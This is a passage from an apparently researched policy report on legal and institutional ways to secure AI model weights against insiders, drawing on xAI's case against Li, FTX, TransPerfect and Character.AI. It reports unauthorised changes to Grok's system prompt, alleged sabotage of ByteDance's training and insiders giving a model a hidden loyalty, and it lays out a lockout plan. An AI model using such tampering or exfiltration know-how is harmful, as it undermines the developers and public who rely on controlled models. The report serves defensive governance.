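*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gave Li three business days, until Friday, 5 September, to surrender his phones, computers, email and cloud storage. He had to give them up for up to 14 days so that a forensic examination could find and delete xAI's confidential information. The order covered only devices and accounts that he had created or used since starting at xAI. He could buy new devices and open new accounts as long as he transferred nothing from the old ones.

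Li also had to provide his passwords, keys and login codes, leave them unchanged during those 14 days, and help xAI recover any he had forgotten. This dealt with the changed password that had blocked the earlier search. He had to list in writing everywhere he had stored xAI's confidential information. The order forbade him to use, copy or pass on that information. It also forbade him to destroy emails, messages or other evidence, even on devices he had already given away.

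The order barred Li from doing any generative AI work at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. He also could not discuss generative AI with those companies' staff, suppliers, consultants or customers, a group that includes much of the industry. California voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. The order fits that policy better than an ordinary non-compete clause would, because the ban was temporary and depended on deletion, but it let xAI decide when that condition was met.

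xAI was the accuser, a competitor of Li's prospective employer, and the party with the most to gain from keeping him out of work. The order set no standard for the confirmation and no deadline for giving it. Li's protection was that the whole order would expire on 7 October unless the judge or the parties extended it. An independent forensic firm that reported to both sides could have confirmed the deletion without this conflict of interest. The order did allow something similar for messages between Li and his lawyers, which an outside firm could copy and redact before xAI saw anything.

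Even an independent examiner could have confirmed only that the information was gone from the devices and accounts it knew about. The order relied on Li to list any others. If he had already sent a copy to someone else, the ban on sharing would have come too late.

### The right not to incriminate oneself

Li's lawyer accepted at the hearing that the judge would issue an order, but warned that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being forced to give evidence against themselves. Typing a password shows that a person controls an account, and providing a list of storage locations could be close to a confession.

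The judge gave Li one day to identify the parts of the order he refused to follow on this ground. Both sides would then file arguments by 8 September. The objection could apply to surrendering devices, giving passwords, listing locations and answering xAI's questions under oath. The judge thought it did not affect the bans on using the information, destroying evidence or working for competitors.

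A suspect can therefore delay the measures that would locate the copies. The bans that take effect immediately depend largely on the suspect obeying them. A final ruling might go either way, because American courts disagree about whether suspects can be forced to reveal passwords. In 2019 Pennsylvania's supreme court held that prosecutors could not force a man to reveal his, and in 2020 New Jersey's supreme court allowed it in another case.

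Companies have no right against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records cannot refuse to produce them on the ground of self-incrimination. A chief executive who held the key to the weights on the company's behalf would have a weaker objection than an employee with a private laptop. It is less clear whether the rule covers a password that exists only in someone's memory. A developer can avoid the question by ensuring that no key depends on one person's memory.

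### Where the Li case stands

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* reports that OpenAI says Li never worked there. xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025, alleging that it had encouraged Li and others to take secrets, and Judge Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026. Courthouse News reports that two of the other former employees had admitted keeping work chats on personal devices and later sharing information from them, and that a third had tried and failed to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI. Lin noted that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of its former employees, but they were not defendants in that suit.

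xAI tried again with a complaint that focused on Li. In June 2026 Lin dismissed it without permission to amend, because asking a job candidate about past work is a normal part of hiring. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) still describes the claims against Li as allegations and mentions no judgment in his own case. The reports on these rulings also do not say whether xAI ever confirmed the deletion.

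### Seizing copies without warning

The order against Li gave him three days' notice that he would lose his devices. If a suspect is likely to use that time to hide a copy, a federal judge can order officers to seize property *ex parte* (at one side's request, before hearing the other) under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016.

The Act reserves this for "extraordinary circumstances". The company must submit sworn facts, and the judge must find that they clearly show all of the following:

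- An ordinary court order would not be enough, because the suspect would evade or ignore it.
- Immediate and irreparable harm will follow without a seizure.
- The harm to the company from refusing outweighs the harm to the suspect's legitimate interests, and substantially outweighs any harm to third parties.
- The company will probably succeed in proving that the information is a trade secret and that the suspect took it by improper means, or conspired to.
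- The suspect actually has the secret and the property to be seized.
- The application describes what officers should seize and, as far as is reasonable, where it is.
- The suspect would destroy, move or hide the material if warned.
- The company has not publicised its request.

Federal officers carry out the seizure. The company's staff may not take part, but the judge can send an independent technical expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The court then takes custody of the material. Neither side may access or copy it before both have had a chance to be heard, and nobody may connect a seized drive to a network without both sides' consent. Anyone with an interest in the material can ask the court to encrypt it.

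The judge may also appoint an outside person, called a special master, to separate the stolen secrets from everything else on the devices and help return the rest to its owner. The special master must agree to keep the contents confidential.

The court must hold a hearing within seven days of the order, unless the suspect and anyone else the order harms agree to another date. At the hearing, the company has to prove the facts behind the seizure, or the judge will cancel or change the order. The company also has to provide security in advance and can be liable for damages if the seizure was wrongful or excessive.

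| | Order against Li | Seizure under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Li's lawyer attended the hearing | None |
| Who collects the devices | Li hands them over | Federal officers |
| Who holds them | Not specified, but xAI gets access | The court |
| Who finds the secrets | An unnamed forensic examiner | A special master, if the judge appoints one |
| Next hearing | Five weeks later | Within seven days |

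In these cases, the court and its special master come closest to being a neutral custodian. But judges have rarely granted seizures. Published decisions from the Act's first years include only a handful, although plaintiffs bring hundreds of suits under it each year. The true number may be somewhat higher, since some applications stay sealed.

One of the first seizure orders came in 2016, when a New York judge let marshals take client contact lists from a former employee of Mission Capital, a finance firm, after he failed to appear at an earlier hearing. The following year, a judge in Li's federal district refused a seizure that Brunswick Rail, a Russian railcar company, had requested against a former manager. The judge instead ordered the man to bring his devices to court and not to touch their contents until then. This gave the court custody without a raid, but it relied on the man to comply.

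Nobody is publicly known to have used the Act to seize a frontier model's weights. The Act would work best for a copy on a disk at a known address. Officers cannot carry away an account on a foreign server, and a suspect could have copied the file again before they arrived. A company that doesn't know where the copies are may be unable to write the description the Act requires.

The Act is even less suited to a case against a chief executive. Only the owner of a trade secret can bring a claim. The company would normally own the weights, and its chief executive usually decides whether it sues, though the board could overrule that decision if it learned of the problem. An executive who misused a model on the company's own machines also may not have obtained anything by improper means, so there might be no stolen copy to seize.

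### Unauthorised changes to Grok

Courts have been less involved when insiders are accused of changing a model or its training. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. The company reversed the change.

A more serious incident came three months later. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered the system prompt of the version of Grok that answers posts on X. Grok's replies to unrelated questions began to mention claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed the same day. On 15 May xAI said that the change was unauthorised, broke its policies and bypassed its normal review of prompt changes.

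xAI promised to stop employees changing the prompt without review, set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, and publish Grok's system prompts so that anyone could inspect them. It announced no lawsuit and did not name the person responsible, so outsiders can't tell how senior that person was or whether he or she lost access.

The change affected what millions of people could read, and a custodian of the weights could not have prevented it. Requiring a second person's approval could have stopped it, but only if the software had blocked prompts without that approval. Publishing the prompt is a weaker check, because a company can publish one prompt and run another. Attestation could detect such a mismatch if the approved fingerprint included the prompt.

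### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging the training of its AI models in June and July 2024. The company said that he was unhappy with how his team had allocated resources, and that he wrote and altered code to disrupt a research project. ByteDance dismissed him in August and informed his university.

The case became public in October, when posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial models were unaffected. The intern reportedly denied responsibility. In November the company sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. Press reports of the suit do not give an outcome. In December a paper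 on image generation, with the intern as first author, won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

ByteDance sought money and an apology, since there was no stolen file to recover. After sabotage, a developer first needs a clean snapshot of the model and a reliable history of the code, so that it can find the last point before the damage. A custodian could hold both. Sabotage of this kind tends to draw attention because training runs fail and colleagues investigate, but an insider who wanted to give a model a hidden loyalty would try to keep every run working normally.

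The intern's access was ordinary for a researcher. Most of the rules on who may read weights would not have stopped him, since he allegedly attacked the code and the training jobs. A second reviewer for the code would have helped, if interns could not change the code after the review.

### Terry Childs and San Francisco's passwords

In 2008 Terry Childs, an employee of San Francisco's city government, locked it out of its own network. He was the main engineer of the network, which carried much of the city's data, including email, payroll and police records, and only he had the passwords to its central equipment. On 9 July, in a meeting with managers and a police officer, he would not provide working passwords. Police arrested him a few days later, and a court set bail at $5 million.

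The network kept running, but the city's other engineers could not manage it. Childs had configured some equipment to erase its settings if it lost power, which made it risky to force a way in. On 21 July, 12 days after the meeting, he gave the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, who visited him in jail.

A jury convicted Childs in 2010 of unlawfully denying the city access to its computer system. The court sentenced him to four years and ordered him to pay about $1.5 million in restitution. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2013.

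Childs maintained that he was protecting the network. He argued that the managers were unqualified and that security policy did not allow him to reveal passwords in front of a room of people, with others listening by telephone. One juror, a network engineer, voted to convict but later criticised the city for letting the situation arise. The city had no clear written procedure for making an engineer hand over control, so the two sides could argue about whether the demand was proper.

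A custodian of weights could end up in the same position. To an outsider, a key holder who refuses a chief executive's improper order looks much like one who is withholding the key to extort the company. The agreement with the custodian should specify who can demand a key share, what form the demand must take, and which court or arbitrator decides if the holder refuses.

Losing the only key to an encrypted model would be worse than losing San Francisco's passwords. The city could have replaced the equipment and rebuilt its settings, at great cost. Nobody can rebuild a properly chosen encryption key, so a developer without another readable copy would have to train the model again. San Francisco didn't get its passwords until about nine days after the arrest, and a more stubborn person might have held out much longer. A threshold scheme avoids this dependence on one person.

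### Who is missing from these cases

In most of these cases, the suspect's conduct was fairly easy to notice. Ding spoke at an investor conference, the recorder was behind a television, and Grok's public output mentioned South Africa. An insider who copied weights carefully and never used them openly would not appear in this record, nor would one whose employer found out and settled the matter privately, perhaps to avoid alarming investors. The cases therefore don't show how common such misconduct is or what share of it companies detect.

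Most of the details come from employers and prosecutors, who had reasons to present their own conduct well. Google stresses its safeguards, and xAI says that its investigation was thorough and that Li obstructed it. Only Ding and Childs have gone through a full trial.

None of the suspects is known to have been running the company. OpenAI removed its chief executive in November 2023, but nobody accused him of taking a model. A closer parallel is the self-driving car company WeRide, which sued its former chief executive and former head of hardware over allegedly copied source code and a rival business called AllRide. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses the case as a guide for AI companies. WeRide had replaced its chief executive before it sued, so he could not tell its lawyers to drop the case.

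In 2019 a judge ordered AllRide and its co-defendants not to use WeRide's trade secrets. A year later he ruled against them as punishment for destroying evidence. AllRide had left on a setting that automatically deleted old emails, and after the order its staff had started using a messaging app that deleted messages automatically. The defendants could do this because they ran AllRide's systems. A chief executive accused while still in office would have the same control over the developer's logs.

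## Court-appointed receivers and custodians

A judge can end that control by appointing a receiver or custodian to take over some or all of the managers' powers. Restraining orders and seizures leave management in place, but a receiver or custodian can instruct the engineers, read the logs and decide whether the company sues its own chief executive. American courts have put outsiders in charge of telemarketing schemes, a profitable translation business and many insolvent companies, but no court is publicly known to have done so at a frontier AI developer because of how somebody used a model.

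### Receivers in US federal courts

Federal judges appoint receivers under their powers of equity, which let them order people to do or stop doing something instead of only awarding money. To ask for a receiver, a plaintiff must also have a separate claim, such as fraud or an unpaid debt. The receiver protects property until the court decides that claim.

In *Canada Life v. LaPeter* (2009), the federal appeals court for the western states listed what a judge should consider before appointing a receiver. The judge asks whether the plaintiff has a valid claim and a good chance of winning, whether the defendant has probably committed fraud, whether someone is about to lose, hide or squander the property, and whether a milder order would be enough. The judge also weighs the harm to each side and considers whether a receiver would help. No single factor decides the matter, and courts call receivership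 an extraordinary remedy.

If a chief executive seemed about to copy the weights, a petitioner could show the danger fairly easily. The petitioner would have more trouble explaining why the judge should appoint a receiver or custodian instead of just suspending the executive's access, unless everyone who would carry out the suspension reports to the executive.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, obtains receivers more routinely than most plaintiffs. It files a complaint under seal, with sworn evidence that a business is deceiving people and would hide money or destroy records if warned. A judge can then issue an *ex parte* order (one made without hearing from the company) that freezes the company's assets, appoints a temporary receiver and gives the receiver access to the offices. Banks often learn of the freeze before the company does. The receiver changes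 the locks and passwords, sends managers away and copies the records. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the defendant agrees to an extension. The defendant can then contest it at a hearing.

In September 2024, the FTC announced that a federal court had put Ascend Ecom, which sold online shops that supposedly earned money with AI tools, under a receiver. Ascend's customers had lost money to false promises, which would usually not be true when an executive privately misuses a model. The FTC might have a case if a developer had told customers that nobody could use its models without safety filters. Even then, an asset freeze would be harder to justify because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the law the FTC normally uses for injunctions does not allow it to recover money for consumers. A freeze preserves money for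 refunds, so the FTC now needs another law that permits refunds.

A full freeze would also be dangerous at an AI developer because it would stop the company from paying its staff and its cloud provider. The judge would have to exempt those payments from the start.

### Four kinds of order in Delaware

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's main business are both Delaware corporations, so a dispute over who controls either one would probably go to the state's Court of Chancery, where judges who specialise in company law decide cases without juries.

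| Order | Who may ask | What they must show | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo order | A shareholder, a director, or an officer whose post is in dispute | A serious dispute over who validly holds office, and a risk of harm in the meantime | Whoever runs the company must stick to ordinary business until the judge rules |
| Custodian | Any shareholder | A deadlock among directors that threatens irreparable injury and that shareholders cannot break; shareholders too divided to elect directors; or an abandoned business | The custodian keeps the business going and normally may not liquidate it |
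| Receiver for an insolvent company | Any shareholder or creditor | Insolvency | The receiver takes charge of the assets and affairs |
| Receiver for a solvent company | Normally a shareholder | Fraud, gross mismanagement or something similar, with an imminent danger of great loss that nothing milder would prevent | The judge sets the receiver's powers |

A Delaware custodian manages a company or breaks ties between the people who do. That is different from a neutral custodian of weights, who may hold only a share of a key. One person could do both jobs if the judge authorized it.

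An employee who suspects the chief executive cannot ask for any of these orders as an employee. The engineer from the earlier example could apply for a custodian after buying or receiving a single share, but many staff at private AI companies hold options or stock units that do not yet make them shareholders. Their best route is to give sworn evidence to an investor or director willing to go to court.

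A status quo order could even help the suspect. If the directors vote to dismiss a chief executive who then disputes the vote, keeping things as they are might mean letting that person keep access to the models. Anyone seeking such an order should ask the judge to address model access separately.

### TransPerfect

TransPerfect, a translation company, was profitable and growing when a Delaware judge ordered its sale. Its founders, Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe, ran it together and were its only directors. Elting owned half the shares, Shawe owned 49%, and his mother owned 1%. By 2014 the founders were fighting over hiring, acquisitions and how much profit to pay out.

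Elting asked for a custodian in May 2014. In August 2015, after a trial, Chancellor Andre Bouchard found that the deadlock threatened the business with irreparable injury. He appointed Robert Pincus, a corporate lawyer, to sell the company and to break ties between the founders until the sale. Delaware's supreme court upheld the sale in February 2017, with one judge dissenting. Shawe won the auction that November by offering $385 million for Elting's half, and the deal closed in May 2018, four years after Elting's request.

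The company's revenue rose 31% in the meantime, from about $471 million in 2014 to $615 million in 2017. A court officer can therefore oversee a working company for years without ruining it, at least when the people who run it day to day stay in their jobs.

The case also shows how slow and expensive a contested custodianship can be. Bouchard found that Shawe had lied under oath and deleted files from a laptop the court had ordered him to hand over, and ordered him to pay about $7.1 million of Elting's legal costs. Shawe complained for years about the custodian's bills. In 2021, three years after the sale, Bouchard awarded Pincus and his law firm more than $3 million in further fees, and the two sides were still fighting over money on appeal in 2022.

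Fifteen months passed between Elting's request and the custodian's appointment to sell. In an emergency, a judge can appoint someone temporarily much faster, but would rely on affidavits and a short hearing instead of a trial.

### Three claims on FTX's assets

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run from the Bahamas, collapsed in November 2022 when it could not repay its customers. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, signed control over to John J. Ray III, who had supervised Enron after its fraud. In *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, Ray (2022) told a Delaware bankruptcy court that he had taken over in the early hours of 11 November and that his first official act was to authorise the bankruptcy filing. Under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, a company's own management normally stays in charge under a judge's supervision. Ray was therefore a new chief executive,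 not a receiver, but he faced the same problem as a receiver, because he had legal authority over a company whose former managers still knew how to move its assets.

Others besides Ray also had a court's backing. On 10 November, a Bahamian court had put FTX Digital Markets, a local subsidiary, under a provisional liquidator, who takes control of a company while the court considers winding it up. On 12 November, the country's financial regulator, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas (2022), acted under a court order to have the subsidiary's digital assets sent to a wallet it controlled. A wallet here is an account on a public ledger, and anyone who knows its private key can spend its contents.

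In between, on the night of 11 November, a thief began draining FTX's wallets. Staff saw the transfers on the public ledger and started moving what was left. According to a 2023 *Wired* article, the custody company BitGo needed time to prepare secure wallets, so a consultant on Ray's team temporarily kept between $400 million and $500 million on a small USB device at home. FTX's managers later put the theft at about $415 million.

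By 17 November the managers had secured about $740 million in new "cold" wallets, whose keys stay offline, according to Ray's declaration, as published by HackerNoon. They accused the Bahamian authorities of directing unauthorised access to FTX's systems, and cited messages suggesting that Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang had made the transfers on the regulator's instructions. In a statement carried by OffshoreAlert's *‘New FTX CEO misrepresented our FTX crypto transfer actions,’ claims Bahamas regulator* (2022), the regulator replied that the new chief executive had misrepresented its actions.

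They also disagreed about the value of the assets the regulator had taken. In late December 2022, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas said they had been worth more than $3.5 billion at the time of transfer. A few weeks later, FTX's managers valued them at $426 million. Much of the difference came from FTX's own token, which had a quoted price but few buyers. The American and Bahamian teams agreed to cooperate in January 2023. By early 2025, lawyers and advisers had charged nearly $1 billion for the US case. Even so, rising prices for FTX's remaining assets helped it repay most customers more than their accounts had been worth in November 2022.

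### Why Ray's appointment did not secure the keys

Ray's appointment changed who was entitled to give orders at FTX, but every existing key still worked for anyone who had a copy, whether or not they were still employed there. So a court order against an AI developer's chief executive will do little until engineers replace the credentials that the executive and any helpers might know.

FTX had made this unusually difficult. Its managers had used an unsecured group email account for top-level access to private keys around the world. Protos' *FTX bankruptcy* suggested that this account may have contributed to the theft. According to Binance's summary of a later report by Ray's team, the key to a wallet holding more than $100 million was stored in a readable file. FTX kept most of its cryptocurrency in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet, and did not require several signatures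 to move it.

Phone numbers were another weak point. In January 2024, US prosecutors charged three people over a scheme to hijack phone numbers and intercept login codes. One unnamed victim, which analysts identified as FTX, had lost more than $400 million. A receiver should secure recovery emails and phone numbers before changing passwords, or an attacker can use them to reset the new passwords.

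The rescuers could save the coins from a thief who already had the keys, as long as they moved the coins first. Once the cryptocurrency network confirms that a coin has moved to a new wallet, no copy of the old key can spend it. The public ledger also showed the rescuers which coins had moved and where they went.

Model weights have neither property. Moving the file to a new server doesn't disable old copies. Encrypting it again protects the new copy, but someone with the old encrypted file and the old key can still decrypt that file. No public ledger records copying, so the original may look untouched after it has been copied. Ray's team could rescue an asset after a thief had gained access to it, but a receiver at an AI developer mainly has to prevent the first unauthorised copy.

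Someone who copies a model's weights, unlike someone who steals a coin, leaves the company able to serve its customers, so the receiver has no reason to rush the weights to a new location. Hurried copying to a consultant's device could create the leak the judge wanted to prevent. The receiver should leave the weights where they are and change who can access them.

### What happened when Character.AI went bankrupt

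Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, filed for Chapter 11 protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, and faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children towards suicide and self-harm. Nobody had accused its leaders of misusing a model, and its management stayed in charge. The case is relevant because a court has to decide who gets a working AI company's models.

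The company has arranged two deals. Disney would pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. The licence would cover tools for building Disney's own products but no finished conversational models, training data or user data, according to an article in the National Law Review. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that a new company, Smirks and Pangs, would get the app, the brand and the AI models for a bid worth more than $32 million. A judge still has to approve both deals, at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

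The bankruptcy began as a fairly ordinary sale, but the buyer's identity soon came into question. Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, and Character.AI chose it as the initial bidder the next day. Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* reports that the company asked to keep the buyer's financial backer secret. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the agreement allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn. CNA has since named the backer as Octave, a venture fund.

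A secret backer would be a far more serious problem with a frontier model. RAND's stricter security levels include vetting people with influence over a developer, but the main purpose of a bankruptcy sale is to raise money for creditors. The highest bidder may be an organisation that a security expert would not trust with the weights.

The judge did appoint a neutral ombudsman to examine part of the sale. The company's policies had left users unsure whether it could sell their conversations, and a federal official who oversees bankruptcies asked for the appointment, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states wanted a broader investigation, but the judge chose the company's narrower version, according to Sullivan (2026), in *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*. Smirks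 and Pangs will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* (2026) points out that an ombudsman reports to the court but cannot veto a sale. The ombudsman's job concerns personal data, and bankruptcy law has no similar officer for dangerous capabilities. A judge who wanted independent advice on whether a buyer could protect a model's weights would have to get it another way, such as by appointing an expert.

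### What an AI company can transfer

Lawyers have begun to write about AI company bankruptcies, but they have few cases to draw on. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), written before Character.AI's filing, found virtually no decisions to guide a court. Lawyers learned little about models from the 2025 failure of Builder.ai, a start-up, because the case mostly concerned claims that the company had exaggerated its AI.

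The first difficulty is ownership, because a company's weights may depend on someone else's model, data or cloud service. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, stresses that bankruptcy gives a company no greater rights than it had before. If the company adapted a licensed model, it may be unable to sell the result without the licensor's consent. The paper deliberately excludes companies that both develop and provide their own model, as every frontier developer does. Such a company would have a simpler claim to its weights, but might still have problems with its training data.

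Spencer Fane's lawyers raise one of these problems. If a supplier of training data can end its licence when the developer becomes insolvent, it is unclear whether the developer must then stop using a model trained on that data, because courts have not decided whether weights are legally separate from the data. A later judgment could therefore take away a model that a receiver had promised to a buyer.

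It is also uncertain whether a developer's existing safety obligations would bind a buyer. The National Law Review article explains that a bankruptcy court can protect a buyer from many claims about the seller's past conduct, but not from liability for its own later conduct. An injunction against the old company does not automatically bind a new owner of its software. If a court had ordered a developer to keep an executive away from a model, the order approving a sale would need to repeat that restriction for the buyer.

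The weights may also be worth much less without the staff. Dick (2026) argues that an AI company's value can depend on unfinished technology and the employees who know how to develop it. Disney agreed to hire at least 60 people from Character.AI, most of its workforce. It had hired the former chief executive as its chief technology officer a month before the filing, according to TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets After Chatbot Company Files*. A buyer can thus get much of an AI company's ability without its model, and a receiver who secured only the weights might lose the rest of the business.

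### A hypothetical first day

In a hypothetical case, the executive from the earlier example is the chief executive of a developer incorporated in Delaware. The developer's six directors split three to three over whether to suspend the executive's access. An investor petitions the Court of Chancery and submits the engineer's sworn account of the logs. On Sunday evening, a judge appoints a temporary receiver for seven days. The sealed order covers the weights, the systems that use them and the related records. The company's managers keep control of everything else, including sales and payroll.

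| Monday | What the receiver does | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Serves the order on the company's cloud hosts through their emergency legal contacts | The hosts can preserve logs and block deletion without alerting the suspect |
| 06:15 | Has the hosts block large transfers out of the network and the creation of new administrators | A copy made after this point would have to use a slower or more conspicuous route |
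| 06:30 | Serves the chief executive, the general counsel and the head of security at the same moment | Nobody can warn anyone else |
| 06:35 | Suspends the chief executive's accounts, open sessions, devices and building pass | A new password alone may leave existing sessions running |
| 07:00 | Secures recovery emails and phone numbers, then top-level accounts, then the keys to the weights and backups | An attacker could otherwise use an old recovery route to undo the later changes |
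| 09:00 | Meets the staff, and confirms that pay, jobs and public services will continue | Rumours will have started |
| 10:00 | Begins a list of every copy of the weights, including laptops and retired models | The receiver now has the access needed to check it |
| 14:00 | Has an outside forensic firm copy the logs, record their checksums and seal one set for the court | The company's own staff cannot later alter the evidence |
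| 18:00 | Reports to the judge | The suspect's lawyers will want an early hearing |

A court order normally binds the company, its officers and people who knowingly help them break it. A cloud host that merely rents out machines is none of these, so the order may not bind it. The simplest solution is for the judge to make the receiver the company's authorised representative, so that the host is following its customer's instructions when it obeys the receiver. The order should also name the host, in case its lawyers hesitate.

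Changing the credentials is the riskiest part of the day, because thousands of programs may use them and any program with outdated credentials will stop working. The receiver's engineers would therefore start with the credentials that people use. They would then replace those used by the public service in stages, with the usual operators on duty.

The safety and security staff need to keep their access, except for anyone who helped the suspect. Some of them watch for customers trying to misuse the model, so sending them home would leave the public less protected during the investigation. Training can continue on the same machines as long as nobody exports the snapshots. Only the few people whose work the receiver has checked keep access to the unfiltered version of the model.

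The evidence will contain trade secrets, employees' messages and perhaps dangerous material that the model produced. A separate team of lawyers should remove the chief executive's conversations with personal lawyers before investigators read the rest. The receiver would give the judge a full report under seal and give the parties a version without the technical secrets. The full report would list which copies the receiver had found, who could still access them, what had stopped working and what was still unaccounted for.

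By evening, the receiver would have much more control over the company's own systems, but the report still could not rule out that a copy of the weights had left before 06:15.

### Where the plan could fail

Most receivers are lawyers or accountants who can read a bank statement without help, but few could tell whether an engineer had really revoked a key. At FTX, Ray brought in Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, and a cybersecurity firm alongside the usual advisers. Chafetz and colleagues likewise think that AI bankruptcies need technical experts working beside the lawyers. A court could appoint an engineer and a lawyer jointly, and require an outside team to test the lockout by trying to get past it.

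Much of this can work even when senior technical staff leave. After founders and the chief technology officer left Neuron Fuel, a children's coding business, a bankruptcy trustee's advisers found replacements and kept it running, according to Jenner & Block, the trustee's law firm. At its sister company Epic!, the advisers had to reconstruct three years of finances from bank statements. But a frontier model depends on rarer skills than a children's app, and the law firm had an incentive to describe its client's work favourably.

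Staff who support the suspect are a bigger threat. A judge can punish employees for destroying files or defying an order, but American courts do not force people to keep working for an employer. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave during the 2023 board crisis. A receiver who takes over the whole company is more likely to provoke the same reaction than one who suspends a single person's access for a week. Extra pay also helps keep staff. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the government's receiver offered its employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their pay.

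Foreign data centres would complicate the first day of a receivership. A federal receiver can gain control of property in other US districts by filing papers there within ten days of appointment, but those papers have no force abroad. The judge can order a US company to shut down its servers in another country and punish it for refusing, but a foreign host might obey a local court or government instead. In the FTX case, two sets of court-backed officials spent weeks accusing each other, though each thought they were protecting creditors. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping the keys for foreign servers in the United States and getting each host to agree in advance whose instructions it will follow.

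Court proceedings are also hard to keep secret, because court files are normally public and reporters can ask a judge to unseal those that aren't. On 16 November 2022 the Bahamian court granted the regulator a sealing order to help protect FTX's transferred assets. A US judge could similarly seal technical details that would help a thief. Sealing the whole case for long would be harder to justify, since the public has a strong interest in knowing that a court has taken control of a powerful model. It seems a sensible compromise to disclose the existence of the order after the first day but keep the security details secret.

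Independent receivers may be hard to find. Most of the engineers best able to supervise a frontier model work for rival developers or their suppliers, or own shares in them. Federal law bars US government employees from serving as receivers in ordinary cases. Professional advisers may have earlier ties to the company, as FTX's lead bankruptcy law firm did. Several creditors and senators objected to that firm, but the judge let it stay. The company also pays the receiver's fees, so a receiver can earn more by staying longer. A judge can require disclosure of clients and investments, set a budget, and forbid the receiver's team to work for a competitor for some time afterwards.

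The receiver might also become the new single point of control. On the night of the FTX theft, hundreds of millions of dollars briefly depended on one consultant and one USB device. A dishonest receiver with a readable copy of the weights could do more damage than the suspect. Anyone who wants to sue a federal receiver over their work normally needs the appointing court's permission, so most of the supervision is left to a busy judge.

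The judge could limit this danger by giving the receiver power to block access to the model but not to use or copy it. Unlocking the weights would require a threshold scheme with holders outside the receiver's firm. The judge's technical expert could read a log of the receiver's actions, and the appointment would end unless the judge renewed it. These limits would slow the receiver down, but they fit the job, which is to hold the model safely while others decide what the executive did.

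### Naming the custodian in advance

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for a court-appointed receiver or custodian of model weights. The nearest work covers parts of the problem. OPAQUE's manifest gives a custodian some control over where a model runs, but it is a technical specification with no role for a judge. The legal articles discuss selling AI assets after a company runs out of money, not locking out the head of a solvent one.

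A developer could still prepare for a receiver with tools that other industries use. Software companies deposit source code with escrow agents, who release it to customers if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. Loan contracts often let the lender ask for a receiver if the borrower defaults. Judges give such a clause weight but do not have to follow it.

Banking offers a more complete precedent. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) acts as receiver for failed US banks that it insures, so nobody has to find a receiver during the emergency. It prepares in secret and often takes over on a Friday so that customers can use their accounts on Monday. Silicon Valley Bank closed on Friday, 10 March 2023, and a temporary bank run by the FDIC opened after the weekend. The FDIC has trained staff, money and a law that defines its powers, none of which a custodian of weights would have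 today.

An AI developer could sign an agreement naming a custodian and a substitute, neither of them a competitor or investor. The custodian would hold one share of the key, keep an up-to-date list of copies, and practise a lockout with the company's engineers every year. Any two independent directors could call for a lockout of up to three days, which would then lapse unless a judge extended it. The company would consent in advance to the custodian serving as the judge's temporary receiver for the weights. The chief executive would keep the right to be heard. Cloud hosts would sign the same agreement, so that they would recognise the custodian's instructions at any hour.

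Advance planning would solve several of the practical problems. The custodian's engineers would already know the systems, and employees would have had time to get used to the arrangement before it involved anyone they admired. A judge would choose a prepared and vetted candidate instead of whichever lawyer was available.

Such an agreement is weak because the people who sign it can usually cancel it. A chief executive under suspicion might replace the custodian, citing cost, or persuade a friendly board to do so. The agreement could require 90 days' notice for any change and forbid changes during an investigation. It could also require the company to deposit several years of the custodian's fees with a third party, so that the company could not withhold payment. A founder with a majority of the votes might still replace the directors who can trigger a lockout, so at such a company, someone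 the founder cannot remove, such as a major customer or a public authority, should also be able to trigger one.

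## Government orders that cut off access to a model

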